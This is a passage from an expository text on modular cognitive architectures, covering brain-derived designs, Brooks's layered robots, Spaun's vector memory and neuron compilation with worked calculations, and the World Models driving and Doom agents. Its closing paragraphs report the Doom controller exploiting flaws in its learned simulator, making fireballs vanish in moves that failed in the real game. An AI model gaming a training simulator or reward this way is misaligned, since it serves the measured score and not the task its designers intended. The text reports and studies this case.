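One recent use of the method shows how much judgement it still requires. In November 2025, Miyamoto, Tawatsuji and Yamakawa published *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of TM25CILsSpiralingHypothesis*, a design for how the basal ganglia turn deliberate actions into habits. They used the hypothesis that control passes from one loop to the next along a spiral of connections. The mouse tracing study they relied on found direct links of the right kind between individual cell groups, but did not demonstrate the large-scale flow. In the component diagram, they merged two pathways, combined three output structures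 into one, and left out the loop for reward and emotion. These simplifications are reasonable, but each changed an anatomical boundary.

*Data for Brain Reference Architecture of SK25LHbDepressionModel*, by Ko, Tawatsuji and Matsui, describes another such design, which covers brain areas linked to depression. Some projects have gone on to build software. *Hippocampal formation-inspired global self-localization* describes a system, designed with the method, that helps a robot work out where it is after someone picks it up and moves it.

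*Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* describes a variant of the method that reverses the order. Designers first divide a broad function into smaller ones, which become the proposed modules, and then check this division against anatomy by looking for brain regions that could perform them. If they find no suitable region, they divide the function differently.

Researchers have also started using brain maps when training large models. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) describes training the experts in multimodal language models to correspond to seven large brain networks. The benefit was greatest where the original model had the most room to improve. The evidence comes from three base models, mostly with a single training run for each combination, so it is too early to say whether other models would gain as much.

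Anatomy's main advantage is that it supplies a list of parts and connections for almost the whole brain, including regions whose function nobody knows. But the functions remain guesses, which is why the Initiative calls its component diagrams hypothetical. Yamakawa also acknowledges that the wiring data are "chimeric", combining human data for the cortex with data from other primates and rodents for much of the rest. Spaun's designers assigned its functions to brain areas too. But brains did not evolve to be inspected by engineers, so their boundaries may not be the easiest to check.

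### Parts derived from the job

Roboticists long divided their machines according to the steps between the camera and the wheels. Shakey, which SRI built in the late 1960s, used sensors to update a model of its surroundings, searched for a plan, and carried it out. This division, usually called sense, model, plan, act, is easy to justify because each stage produces what the next one needs. It also helps engineers find faults. If the robot hits a box, they can check whether the box was missing from the model or the plan went through it.

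Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to this division in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). Signals from the sensors must pass through every stage to reach the wheels, so the robot can do nothing until all the stages work, and the slowest stage delays every response. Suppose sensing takes 0.1 seconds, updating the model 1 second, planning 5 seconds and acting 0.1 seconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 3.1 metres before it reacted to a new obstacle. Running the stages in parallel would let it react more often, but each reaction would still take 6.2 seconds.

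Brooks divided the robot by behaviour instead. The lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Each layer had its own route from sensors to motors. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, and if the higher layer failed, the lower one kept working. An engineer could therefore build the lowest layer first and test it as a complete robot.

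Ballard, Kit and colleagues (2013) say in *A Hierarchical Modular Architecture for Embodied Cognition* that this approach has had a huge impact on robotics but has not satisfactorily solved the problem of scaling up. Behaviours get harder to coordinate as more of them interact. Five behaviours form 10 pairs that might conflict, and fifty form 1,225. Many roboticists settled on three tiers, with fast reactions at the bottom, slow planning at the top, and a middle tier that sequences actions.

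The digit task is also a problem for a purely reactive design, because the digit has gone by the time the question mark appears. A system that reacts only to the current image cannot produce the right drawing. Brooks's layers could each store some information, but if several behaviours need the same digit, a shared memory is the obvious solution.

The better division also depends on what the designers expect to change. With a single visual module, a new camera should affect only that module, but in Brooks's scheme it could affect every layer that uses vision. His layers are better if the camera stays the same and the robot keeps acquiring behaviours.

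### Can vision be separate from the task?

Ballard and colleagues object to a visual module for a different reason. They say that ACT-R "appends vision as a module" and so assumes that an image can be divided into objects before the agent's goal is known. In their view, the agent extracts only the information it needs for each task.

Their best evidence comes from people walking through a virtual environment in which they had to pick up litter and avoid obstacles that differed from the litter only in colour. People looked at the centre of objects they wanted to pick up and at the edges of objects they wanted to avoid. In another experiment, people moving virtual blocks looked at a block's colour once, at the start, and then often missed a change of colour even after being told to watch for one.

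Ballard and colleagues define each module as a task, such as following the path or avoiding obstacles, with its own states and actions. About four modules can be active at a time. On this account, working memory is the process of tracking each active task's progress.

These experiments show that goals affect where people look and what they retain, but not that the brain needs separate mechanisms to find the edge of an obstacle and the centre of a piece of litter. One visual module could do both if it accepted requests such as "give me the nearest edge of the red object". The Common Model allows this because a rule can adjust perception. Ballard's own design has a level of visual and motor routines beneath the task modules, so it also separates seeing from the goal it serves.

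Accepting requests makes the module harder to test. If it can receive 20 different requests, an engineer has to test it on combinations of images and requests, which could mean 20 times as many cases. To keep the module easy to check, a designer should limit the number of requests it accepts.

### Where control of gaze belongs

Suppose the digit agent gets a camera that can turn, and the digit may be anywhere on a wall. Gaze control could belong to the visual module, because it determines what the agent sees. It could also belong to the motor module, because motors turn the camera, or to working memory, which stores where the agent has already looked. Among existing architectures, EPIC has a motor processor for the eyes, while ACT-R's visual module shifts attention when a rule triggers the shift.

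It helps to ask what information the decision needs. The area of sharp vision in the human eye covers only about one degree, so tasks have to compete for it. In the method that Ballard and colleagues describe, gaze goes to the task for which a look would most improve the agent's next action:

gain from looking = expected value of the best action after looking − value of the best action now.

A hypothetical robot can go straight or swerve. There is a 30% chance that an obstacle blocks the way, and hitting it loses 10 points. There is an 80% chance that litter lies ahead, and collecting it gains 4. Swerving avoids the obstacle but misses the litter, so it scores 0. If the robot doesn't look, its best choice is to go straight, which has an expected score of 0.8 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.2.

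If the robot checks for the obstacle first, it will swerve when the way is blocked and go straight otherwise, which is worth 0.7 × 3.2 = 2.24, a gain of 2.04. If it checks for the litter instead, it will go straight only when the litter is there, which is worth 0.8 × (4 − 3) = 0.8, a gain of 0.6. The robot should therefore check for the obstacle.

In a simulation of a walker with three tasks, this method worked better than taking the tasks in turn or choosing one at random. The calculation uses the values of both tasks and the agent's uncertainty about each, but no pixels or motor angles. It fits naturally in action selection, which already has to weigh one task against another. Working memory supplies the uncertainty estimates, the visual module outputs what it detects, and the motor module turns the camera.

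Keeping the camera steady is a separate problem because corrections can't wait for a rule. If the robot's head turns at 100 degrees per second, a 50 ms wait will let the target slip by five degrees, which is five times the width of sharp vision in the human eye. The motor module should therefore receive information about the target's movement directly from the visual module, though action selection would still choose the target. Brooks wanted short routes of this kind, and the Common Model's link from perception to action allows for one.

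### Writing down each module's role

After choosing the boundaries, designers need to record them precisely enough for someone else to test. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's guide is a useful starting point. Designers following it record what each component must do for the larger system, what its mechanism can do in any setting, its interface, and what its output means.

The guide's example is two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, so that the stronger input wins wherever the circuit is used. A designer can give this circuit the job of choosing an action, but it does that job only if its inputs represent the strength of the case for each action.

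The guide has no fields for what a component may store or what it must not do, and an engineer worried about leakage needs both. The description below is for the digit agent with the movable camera.

| Module | Inputs | Outputs | May store | Must not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual module | Current image; requests such as "find a digit" | Each object's label, position and confidence; the target's movement across the image | The target's last position, for up to 100 ms | Keep a digit after it disappears; choose where to look |
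| Working memory | Descriptions from the visual module; commands to store or clear them | Stored digits in order; places already searched and when | Up to seven digits; the search record | Receive images; alter a stored digit; command movements |
| Motor module | A digit to draw or a place to look; joint positions; the target's movement | Torques for the arm and camera | The stroke in progress | Choose the digit or the gaze target; use the target's movement for anything except steadying the camera |
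| Action selection | Confidence and positions from the visual module; the search record; motor status | Requests, commands and routes between modules | The current step of the task; the value of each outcome | Store digits; receive images; set torques |

The 100 ms allowance is a deliberate exception. To help keep the camera steady, the visual module must measure movement, and it needs a little memory to do so because a single image isn't enough. In the ball-catching agent, the same ability in the visual module counted as leakage because the designer had assigned it to working memory.

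Leaving out connections enforces some of the prohibitions, such as the ban on images reaching working memory. Whether the others hold depends on what a trained module learns to do with the inputs it is allowed. For example, the visual module could encode an old digit in the few numbers it may keep for tracking, and refresh them each time a new image arrives.

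## A hand-specified example, from image to pen stroke

Spaun's designers wrote down most of what its modules compute before they built them, so it shows how much a designer can know about an agent's parts in advance. They built it for a different purpose, which Eliasmith describes in *Building a Behaving Brain* as reverse engineering, or working out how the brain's components produce behaviour by building something similar. He hoped it would lead to medical treatments, better algorithms and computer chips that work more like neurons. Other brain simulations of the time had up to 500 billion neurons, but they didn't see, remember or move, which he thought made them hard to judge as models of a brain. Spaun's 2.5 million neurons represent about 20 of the brain's roughly 1,000 areas. He wanted to show how the same areas can work together in different ways on different tasks.

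Suppose Spaun has to remember a 2 followed by a 7. It receives seven images: an A, a 3, an opening bracket, the 2, the 7, a closing bracket and a question mark. The first two, "A3", are the code for recalling a list. Each image stays on the screen for 150 ms, followed by a 150 ms blank. The question mark appears 1.8 seconds after the start, and Spaun should then write the 2 and then the 7.

### From pixels to a concept

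The visual module passes the 784 pixels of each image through layers of 1,000, 500, 300 and 50 units. The first layer has more units than the image has pixels, but each later layer is smaller, so the network has to represent the image with fewer and fewer numbers. The designers trained this network in advance on natural images and handwritten digits as an *autoencoder*, which learns to compress an input and then rebuild it from the compressed version. This training doesn't require labels for the digits.

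The output is a list of 50 numbers, an example of what Eliasmith calls a *semantic pointer*. A semantic pointer is a compressed version of the data it points to, so similar pictures have similar pointers, and another module can expand a pointer to recover much of the original detail. A pointer in ordinary programming also leads to a larger amount of data, but it is only a short address and contains no information about the data stored there.

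These 50 numbers capture some of the handwriting style as well as the digit's identity. In one task, Spaun has to copy a digit in the style of the original. To make this possible, Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith chose five handwritten examples of each digit and wrote an arm movement to match each one (*A Perception-Cognition-Action Model Using Spiking Neurons*, 2012). They then calculated a linear function from the visual pointers to the movements. When Spaun sees a new 2, the function produces a movement that matches its style, with a loop at the bottom if the original had one.

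To recall a list, Spaun needs only the identities of the digits, so another module converts the visual pointer into a pointer for a concept, such as TWO. The designers constructed the concept pointers themselves. ONE is a random vector, and combining it with a second random vector, ADD-ONE, gives TWO. Combining TWO with ADD-ONE gives THREE, and so on. Spaun can therefore count by repeating one operation.

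### Opening and closing routes

A module modelled on the basal ganglia controls where each pointer goes next. It applies if-then rules, and Stewart and colleagues list the ones for recognising a single digit. Adapted to the list task, they are roughly as follows:

1. If the image is an A, put a "new task" marker in the part of working memory that keeps track of the task.
2. If that marker is present, replace it with whatever the visual module detects next. In this trial, that is a 3.
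3. If the image is an opening bracket, open the route from the visual side to the part of working memory that stores digits.
4. If the image is a question mark and the current task is 3, open the route from working memory to the motor side.

Another rule uses the closing bracket as the sign that the list has ended.

Each condition is a vector. The input stage of the basal ganglia measures how well each condition matches what the other modules currently contain by taking the *dot product*, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The output stage normally inhibits every action. When one rule matches better than the others, the output stage stops inhibiting that rule's action, and the corresponding route opens. The match doesn't have to be perfect, so if a smudged question mark scores 0.6 where a clear one would score 1, the recall rule still wins as long as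 no other rule scores higher.

Spaun uses the same rules in every task. Only the current image and the contents of working memory determine which rule applies, so the experimenter can change the task by showing Spaun a different code.

### Storing a list in a single vector

Spaun could store a list by adding up the vectors for its digits, but TWO + SEVEN is the same as SEVEN + TWO, so the order would be lost. It therefore combines each digit with a vector for its position before adding it to the memory. Eliasmith calls this *binding*, and the operation is *circular convolution*:

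(a ⊛ b)_k = Σ_j a_j · b_(k−j),

where the subscripts wrap around, so that the position before the first entry is the last one. The result has as many entries as a and b.

Real semantic pointers have many more entries, but four are enough to do the calculation by hand. Let position 1 be P1 = (0, 1, 0, 0) and position 2 be P2 = (0, 0, 1, 0). Convolving a vector with P1 shifts its entries one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front, and P2 shifts them two places. Let TWO = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and SEVEN = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

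TWO ⊛ P1 = (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0),

SEVEN ⊛ P2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0),

and the memory trace is their sum, (0.6, 1.6, 0.6, 0).

To find the first digit, Spaun reverses the binding with P1, which here means shifting the trace one place to the left. The result is (1.6, 0.6, 0, 0.6). Its dot product with TWO is 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.64, and with SEVEN it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the first digit was a 2. Shifting the trace two places to the left instead gives (0.6, 0, 0.6, 1.6), which scores 0.48 against TWO and 1.64 against SEVEN.

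Spaun can also use the same trace to answer "Where was the 2?", which is part of another of its tasks. It reverses the binding with TWO and compares the result with the positions. In this example, position 1 scores 1.64 and position 2 scores 0.48.

P2 is P1 convolved with itself. Spaun generates its positions this way, starting from a random vector, so it can make as many as a list requires. The starting vector has to be *unitary*, meaning that convolving it with itself doesn't change its length. Otherwise, the vectors for later positions could grow or shrink.

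### Why more dimensions reduce errors

If memory were perfect, the first digit would have scored 1 against TWO and 0 against SEVEN. The scores were higher because the 7 stays in the trace after unbinding position 1, with its entries rearranged into the vector (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). If that were the vector for FIVE, then FIVE would also score 1.64, and the scores would not distinguish a 2 from a 5 as the first digit, even though no 5 had been shown.

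Such coincidences are less likely when the vectors have more entries, because more chance matches and mismatches cancel each other out. The dot product of two unrelated random vectors of length 1 averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√D, where D is the number of entries. The standard deviation is 0.5 for 4 entries, 0.14 for 50 and about 0.045 for 500.

For a list of n digits, the other n − 1 digits all interfere, and the standard deviation is roughly √((n − 1)/D). With seven digits, this is 1.2 for 4 entries, 0.35 for 50 and 0.11 for 500, while the right digit scores about 1 in each case. Leaving aside noise in the neurons, mistakes would be fairly common with 50 entries and very rare with 500.

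More dimensions also require more neurons. *Optimizing Semantic Pointer Representations for Symbol-Like Processing in Spiking Neural Networks* (Gosmann and Eliasmith, 2016) reports that a single group of neurons representing the whole vector must grow in proportion to D² to keep the noise constant. If designers split the vector among many small groups, the total number of neurons grows only in proportion to D. Going from 50 to 500 dimensions then takes ten times as many neurons instead of a hundred.

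The tensor product, another way to bind vectors, multiplies every entry in one vector by every entry in the other and keeps all the products. It loses much less information, but two vectors of 500 entries produce 250,000 numbers, and binding the result to a third vector produces 125 million. Circular convolution adds these products together in groups, so the result always has 500 entries. In *Biological cognition*, a draft chapter of his book on the architecture, Eliasmith accepts the errors this compression causes as part of the theory. He calls the architecture a system that is "guaranteed to fail" and thinks a theory of cognition should explain people's mistakes as well as their successes.

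### From the question mark to the arm

When the question mark appears, the contents of working memory begin to move towards the motor modules. A decoding module unbinds position 1. The result is only approximately TWO, so Spaun has to match it to a familiar vector before using it.

The next module maps TWO to a motor command, which expands into a series of points that trace a 2 in Spaun's own handwriting. A controller then computes how to move the hand through the points and converts this into torques at the joints. The motor module thus expands a compact command into a long sequence of detailed ones, unlike the visual module, which compresses its input. Another module controls the timing, so that the arm finishes the 2 before it receives the command for the 7.

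Spaun draws a dash when it has no answer. In one of Eliasmith's examples, the list was 4 2 5 3 4 2 and the response was 4 2 5 – 4 2. The memory had lost the fourth digit but kept the positions of the digits after it.

### Turning equations into neurons

These operations act on vectors, but Spaun runs on simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses called spikes. The designers used the *Neural Engineering Framework* to convert the vector operations into networks of these neurons. *A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework* (Stewart, 2012) compares the framework to a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a particular machine. A designer specifies the neurons' properties, the values they should represent and the functions they should compute, and the framework solves for the connection weights.

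It starts with *encoding*. Each neuron i has a preferred direction e_i, and it responds most strongly to vectors that point that way. Its activity for a vector x is

a_i(x) = G[α_i (e_i · x) + J_i],

where α_i is the neuron's gain, J_i is a constant background current, and G describes how the neuron turns current into spikes. The designers chose the preferred directions at random.

*Decoding* recovers an estimate of x from the activity of the whole group:

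x̂ = Σ_i a_i(x) d_i.

The framework chooses the decoders d_i that minimise the squared error over the range of values the group has to represent:

E = ½ ∫ [x − Σ_i a_i(x) d_i]² dx.

To compute a function f(x), the method replaces the first x inside the brackets with f(x) and solves again for the decoders. The neurons respond as before, but the new decoders estimate f(x) from their activity.

The decoders and encoders together determine the connections. The weight from neuron i in one group to neuron j in the next is

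ω_ij = α_j (e_j · d_i).

In a minimal example, x is a single number between −1 and 1, and there are two neurons. The first fires at 100x spikes per second when x is positive, and the second fires at −100x spikes per second when x is negative. Each is silent otherwise. The best decoders are 0.01 and −0.01. If x is 0.5, the first neuron fires 50 times per second, which decodes to 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. For a receiving neuron with a gain of 200 and a preferred direction of +1, the connection weights are therefore 2 and −2.

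For computing x² from the same two neurons, the least-squares decoders are both 0.0075. They give an estimate of 0.375 at x = 0.5, where the correct answer is 0.25. Two neurons are too few to reproduce a curve, but a large group of neurons that start to fire at different values of x can give a much more accurate estimate.

Working memory uses the same method. If a group of neurons connects back to itself with weights that compute f(x) = x, its activity sustains itself, so the group retains the vector after the picture has gone. Small errors accumulate, and the memory gradually fades. For binding, the framework first applies a Fourier transform, which turns circular convolution into multiplying pairs of numbers. Because the transform is linear, it can be built into the connection weights, and the neurons only have to do the multiplications.

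This procedure replaces training for most of Spaun. Eliasmith used it because it was much faster than learning the same functions, and he doesn't claim that brains find their connections this way.

### How well Spaun performs

Besides copying, recognising and recalling digits, Spaun can count, answer questions about a list, choose between gambles and complete two kinds of pattern. Eliasmith reports that Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen in training, compared with about 98% for people. The comparison is only approximate because the human figure comes from a study that used a different collection of handwritten digits.

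In one pattern task, Spaun is shown 5, 55, 555, then 2, 22, 222, then 1, 11 and a question mark. It calculates the vector that would turn each item into the next, averages these vectors and applies the average to the last item. In this example, it wrote 111. The task resembles part of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test, and Eliasmith gives success rates of 88% for Spaun and 89% for people.

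The 88% is adjusted from a raw score of 75% over 40 runs (95% confidence interval 60% to 88%). People taking the test choose from eight answers, while Spaun has to write its own. To allow for this, Eliasmith assumed that Spaun would have picked the right option in half of the cases it got wrong, which gives 75% + 0.5 × 25% ≈ 88%. Assuming random guesses among the eight options in those cases would give about 78%. Nobody gave Spaun the options, so we can't tell from these runs which adjustment is better.

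The comparison for list recall is more direct. Like people, Spaun remembered the first and last digits of a list better than the ones in the middle. An experiment with people provided an average score for each position in lists of four to seven digits, giving 22 averages (4 + 5 + 6 + 7). Of these, 17 fell within the 95% confidence intervals from 40 versions of Spaun with different randomly chosen neurons. If the model's true averages were identical to the human ones, about 21 should have fallen within them. The model therefore reproduces the overall pattern well, but not every detail. The designers had set the memory's rate of decay using other experiments, rather than by fitting it to these scores.

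Spaun took about 419 ms per step when counting silently, while people took 344 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 135 ms. Spaun's times varied less than people's, which Eliasmith attributes to the model's simplicity.

Some abilities needed few extra neurons because they reused existing modules. The task based on the intelligence test required only 900, all in the basal ganglia and the thalamus, which passes on their decisions. An additional working-memory network would have needed about 200,000. But simulating one second of Spaun's activity took about 2.5 hours on a computing cluster, so a four-second trial took about ten hours.

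### What the designers know about each part

The designers obtained the parts of Spaun in different ways, and this affects what they can say about each one before testing it.

| Part | Source of its operation | What the designers know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Visual compression | Training on natural images and digits | The size of the output and the goal of the training, but not what each of the 50 numbers means |
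| Concepts and working memory | Vectors and a binding operation that the designers chose | The ideal memory trace for any list |
| Action selection | Written rules, plus learning from rewards in one task | Which route each rule opens |
| Motor control | Control equations and chosen pen strokes | The intended path of the pen for each digit |

For the specified parts, the designers know the intended calculation exactly, but they still have to measure how closely the neurons approximate it. Eliasmith lists several sources of error, including fluctuations in neural activity, imperfect decoders, and interference between items in memory, and says that his team had not analysed them systematically. Still, if Spaun recalls a 5 instead of a 2, an engineer can compare the memory trace, then the unbound vector, then the motor command with their ideal versions until she finds the step where the error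 first appears. Nobody specified what the 50 visual numbers should be, so she has no ideal list to compare them with, though she can check whether the next module outputs the right concept.

Videos of Spaun show thought bubbles with words such as "TWO" above the simulated brain. Software produces these labels by decoding a vector from the spikes and comparing it with a list of known vectors. Removing the labels would not change the model's behaviour. They also leave out some of what the neurons represent. In the example above, the unbound vector (1.6, 0.6, 0, 0.6) would be labelled TWO, although the last 0.6 comes entirely from the 7.

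Labels for concepts are still easier to trust than labels that researchers attach to a trained network after studying it. Spaun's designers chose the vector for TWO before they built the memory, and they calculated the connections so that other modules would treat that vector as a two. The viewer's label and the model's operations therefore rely on the same code.

The functional divisions on the diagrams are also mainly there to help people understand the model. In his talk *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) said he would make the model look very structured for this reason, but that the computer simulates individual neurons sending spikes to one another.

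Fixed connections make the assigned roles more stable. Spaun's connection weights change only in the gambling task, where it must learn which of three choices currently gives the most reward. In the other tasks, it adapts by storing new information in its neurons' activity, as when it works out a pattern. Working memory can't gradually take over part of the visual module's job, because no training process is changing either module. But Spaun also can't learn a completely new task. Someone has to write the new task's rules and, if necessary, build another module.

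A later study tested the role of one of Spaun's memories. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had objected that the first version was "not a brain model" because its neurons were so simple. *BioSpaun* (Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo, 2016) replaced some of these neurons with detailed models of real cells and simulated a drug that blocks the cells' sodium channels. When about 20% of the channels were blocked in the memory that keeps track of the current task, Spaun often gave no answer when counting. In list recall, it started to write the digits but stopped before the end.

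Both failures are consistent with the memory's assigned role. Spaun had stored the digits correctly but lost the information about what to do with them. The visual module was more robust. Blocking half of the channels in its final layer made recognition only slightly worse, although blocking 72% reduced it to chance.

### Small tasks and a great deal of hand design

Spaun deals almost entirely with the digits from 0 to 9. It can't move its eye or shift its attention, so it has no control over what it sees. Some of the original model was also less brain-like than the diagrams suggest. Only the last of the four visual layers used spiking neurons, because the other three would have needed about 250,000 more, which was too many for the available computers.

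The design also drew on earlier work. Choo writes in *Spaun 2.0* that the original combined six existing models of particular abilities. For each one, researchers had already decided what to represent, which operations to use and how to connect them to the rest. Eliasmith points out that a spike-based learning rule could produce every element of Spaun. He adds that such a rule needs error signals, and that nobody has worked out how a brain could generate the right ones for a structure this complex. Learning the elements one at a time would also not explain how they could develop together in a working system.

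Eliasmith argued that Spaun's variety of tasks set it apart from the artificial intelligence of the time, when most systems had a single skill. General-purpose models now do a far wider range of tasks than Spaun.

### Spaun 2.0 and its successors

Spaun 2.0 can perform 12 tasks. It has 6.3 million neurons and about 20 billion connections according to Eliasmith, or about 6.6 million neurons according to Choo's thesis. The model can recognise colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, adjust its arm movements to unfamiliar forces, and follow simple instructions, such as to write an 8 whenever it sees a police car. It can also use the answer to one question to help answer the next. According to Eliasmith, every part now uses spiking neurons.

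The architecture stayed much the same, and most changes made individual parts larger or more sophisticated. This is some evidence that Spaun's modules can be replaced, as a modular design should allow. However, Choo had to reorganise and rebuild the model before adding the new abilities, so the original divisions had not made these changes easy enough.

*A neural model of short-term and intermediate-term memory using neuro-symbolic representations* (Chouinard and Eliasmith, 2026) revises the theory of memory by adding a store that lasts longer than working memory and depends on temporary changes in the connections between neurons. With few changes to its settings, the model produced results similar to people's on three tasks involving word meanings or locations. It still uses semantic pointers. *Symbols, Dynamics, and Maps* describes how researchers have extended these pointers to continuous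 quantities such as positions in space, so an agent can bind an object to the place where it saw it.

In *Semantic map learning and externalization in an embodied neural agent*, Simone, Steffen and colleagues (2026) gave this ability to an agent with networks for vision, memory, walking and arm control. The agent explores a virtual beach, learns where objects are, and later points to the remembered locations and indicates how confident it is. Like people who did the same task, it was more accurate when it was more confident.

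Another 2026 agent combines a specified module with a trained one. Steffen, DeWolf and colleagues (2026), in *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control*, simulated a full-size humanoid robot that can walk along a path and draw digits in the air. A model of the basal ganglia switches between the two based on its input values for "walk" and "draw".

The arm controller follows equations that the designers wrote down. Its main term is

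u = J(q)ᵀ M(q) k (x_target − x_hand),

where q is the list of joint angles, J relates movements of the joints to movements of the hand, M accounts for the arm's inertia, and k sets the strength of the correction. Separate groups of neurons calculate the contributions of errors in the three spatial directions, so an engineer knows what each group should output for any position of the arm. In a test lasting 15 seconds, the hand came within 4 cm of 16 successive targets.

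For walking, the researchers took an existing network that had been trained by reinforcement learning on flat ground. It turns 69 inputs, such as the desired speed and the current joint positions, into target angles for 19 joints. They replaced each of its 384 hidden units with 20 spiking neurons, and the new network followed nearly the same path as the original, with slightly more sway. The design specifies which hidden unit each group of neurons replaced, but this doesn't explain what that unit contributes to walking. When the researchers silenced a random half of the groups, the walking rhythm stopped. This showed that walking depended on the network, but it didn't show what any particular group did.

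The robot also doesn't yet have a module to keep its balance, so the simulation fixes its pelvis in place while it draws.

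## A learned example with vision, memory and controller networks

Spaun's designers calculated most of its connections, so they knew what most of its parts were supposed to compute. Training can also produce a similar set of parts. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) divided an agent into a vision network, a memory network and a controller. They chose each network's inputs, outputs and objective, and left the rest to training. Later agents are far more capable, but this one is still the clearest small example because each network has its own objective and other researchers have rebuilt the agent with parts changed.

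Its first task is a computer game, seen from above, in which the agent drives a car around a randomly generated track. The agent gains points for each new piece of track it reaches and loses a few as time passes. The game counts as solved if the agent averages at least 900 points over 100 tracks, which allows very few driving mistakes.

### Three networks with three objectives

The vision network, V, turns each frame of 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels in three colours) into 32 numbers. This is a *latent vector*, a list of numbers that a trained network produces, with no meaning fixed in advance for each number. V is a variational autoencoder. Like Spaun's visual network, it learns by compressing images and rebuilding them, but it gives each frame a range of possible codes and picks one at random. Training minimises

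‖x − x̂‖² + KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where x is the frame, x̂ is the rebuilt frame, and q(z|x) is the distribution of codes z for that frame. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, which limits how much information they can carry.

The memory network, M, is a recurrent network. It has a hidden state h of 256 numbers, which it updates at every step from the old state, the current code and the latest action a. Training adjusts M to predict the next code, by minimising

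−log P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t).

M's prediction is a mixture of five bell curves rather than a single guess, because the same situation can develop in different ways.

The controller, C, calculates the steering, acceleration and braking directly from the code and the hidden state:

a_t = W[z_t h_t] + b.

The controller has 32 + 256 = 288 inputs, three outputs and three constants, so it has only 288 × 3 + 3 = 867 parameters. It serves as both the action-selection module and the motor module.

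| Network | Parameters | Objective | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (V) | 4,348,547 | Rebuild each frame from its code | Frames from 10,000 games with random actions |
| Memory (M) | 422,368 | Predict the next code | Codes and actions from the same games |
| Controller (C) | 867 | Get the highest score | New games that the agent plays itself |

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the networks in the order of the table and left each one unchanged once it was finished. They trained V and M without using the score. For C, they used an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly different controllers and generates new ones based on the best. Each generation had 64 controllers that played 16 games each, and training took 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million games. This method works for up to a few thousand parameters, which is one reason they made C so small.

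They could have trained V and M together, but found it more practical to train them separately, which took less than an hour for each. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), adds that M needs only the codes and not the images, so it can learn from whole games of 1,000 frames at once. Training V and M before the controller also makes it easier to tell what each part does, because the search for a high score can't change V or M.

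### What the car-racing scores show about memory

When C received only V's code, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, and the agent averaged 632 ± 251 points. This controller had 99 parameters, so it might have done badly because it was too simple. To test this, Ha and Schmidhuber tried a larger one with 40 extra units and 1,443 parameters, more than the controller in the full system. The larger controller scored 788 ± 141. The full system, with M's hidden state as an additional input, scored 906 ± 21.

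The figures after the ± signs measure how much the scores varied over 100 tracks. The uncertainty in each average is about a tenth of that, or 25, 14 and 2 points, so chance differences in track difficulty can't explain the gaps between the averages. The scores don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

M's hidden state clearly helped the controller, but the benefit could have come from M's learned predictions or from any trace of the previous frames. A single frame doesn't show how fast the car is moving, and even a poor predictor might retain enough of the past to reveal the car's speed.

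Three later experiments help separate these explanations. *Reproducing "World Models"* (Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan, 2018) rebuilt the agent and also tested it with an untrained M. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (Risi and Stanley, 2019) trained all three networks end to end. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) left out M and used a search algorithm to design the controller's connections.

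| Experiment | Vision | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber, small controller | Learned to rebuild frames | None | 632 ± 251 |
| Ha and Schmidhuber, larger controller | Learned to rebuild frames | None | 788 ± 141 |
| Ha and Schmidhuber, full system | Learned to rebuild frames | Learned to predict codes | 906 ± 21 |
| Tallec and colleagues | Learned to rebuild frames | Learned to predict codes | 860 ± 120 |
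| Tallec and colleagues | Learned to rebuild frames | Random parameters | 870 ± 120 |
| Risi and Stanley | Learned only from the score | Learned only from the score | 903 ± 72 |
| Risi and Stanley | Random parameters | Random parameters | Did not learn to drive |
| Gaier and Ha | Learned to rebuild frames | None | 893 ± 74 |

The untrained M was as useful as the trained one. Tallec and colleagues suggest that even a random recurrent network retains some information about earlier frames, including the car's speed, and that this is enough for the task. Their trained version scored lower than the original, which they attribute to having less computing power. Learned predictions may therefore still account for the last few dozen points.

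Gaier and Ha's result suggests that the task barely needs a memory. With a better controller, an agent using vision alone came within seven points of the threshold. The score of 788 was therefore not the limit for an agent without M, and the original comparison overstated the memory's importance.

Risi and Stanley used a genetic algorithm that made random changes to the networks and kept the agents that drove best. The algorithm never rewarded V for rebuilding frames or M for predicting codes, yet the agent solved the game. When they left V and M random and changed only C, the agent failed. Since Tallec and colleagues had succeeded with a trained V and a random M, it seems that vision needed training and memory did not, although the two teams trained their controllers differently.

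Risi and Stanley also looked at what their networks had learned. They could train a decoder to rebuild track images from the evolved V's codes, but not from a random V's codes. M's hidden state changed more near corners, which they interpret as a sign that the agent relies on prediction there. This is weaker evidence, because the images and steering commands that M receives probably also change more near corners, and that alone could make its state vary more.

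### How the controller exploited the memory network

In the second task, set in the game Doom, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. A game lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the agent succeeds if it survives more than 750 steps on average. This time the controller, which has 1,088 parameters, never played the real game during training. M had learned from random play to predict the next code and whether the agent would die, so Ha and Schmidhuber used M as a simulated game in which to train the controller.

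In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and sometimes made fireballs disappear as they began to form. These movements did not work in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode as "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

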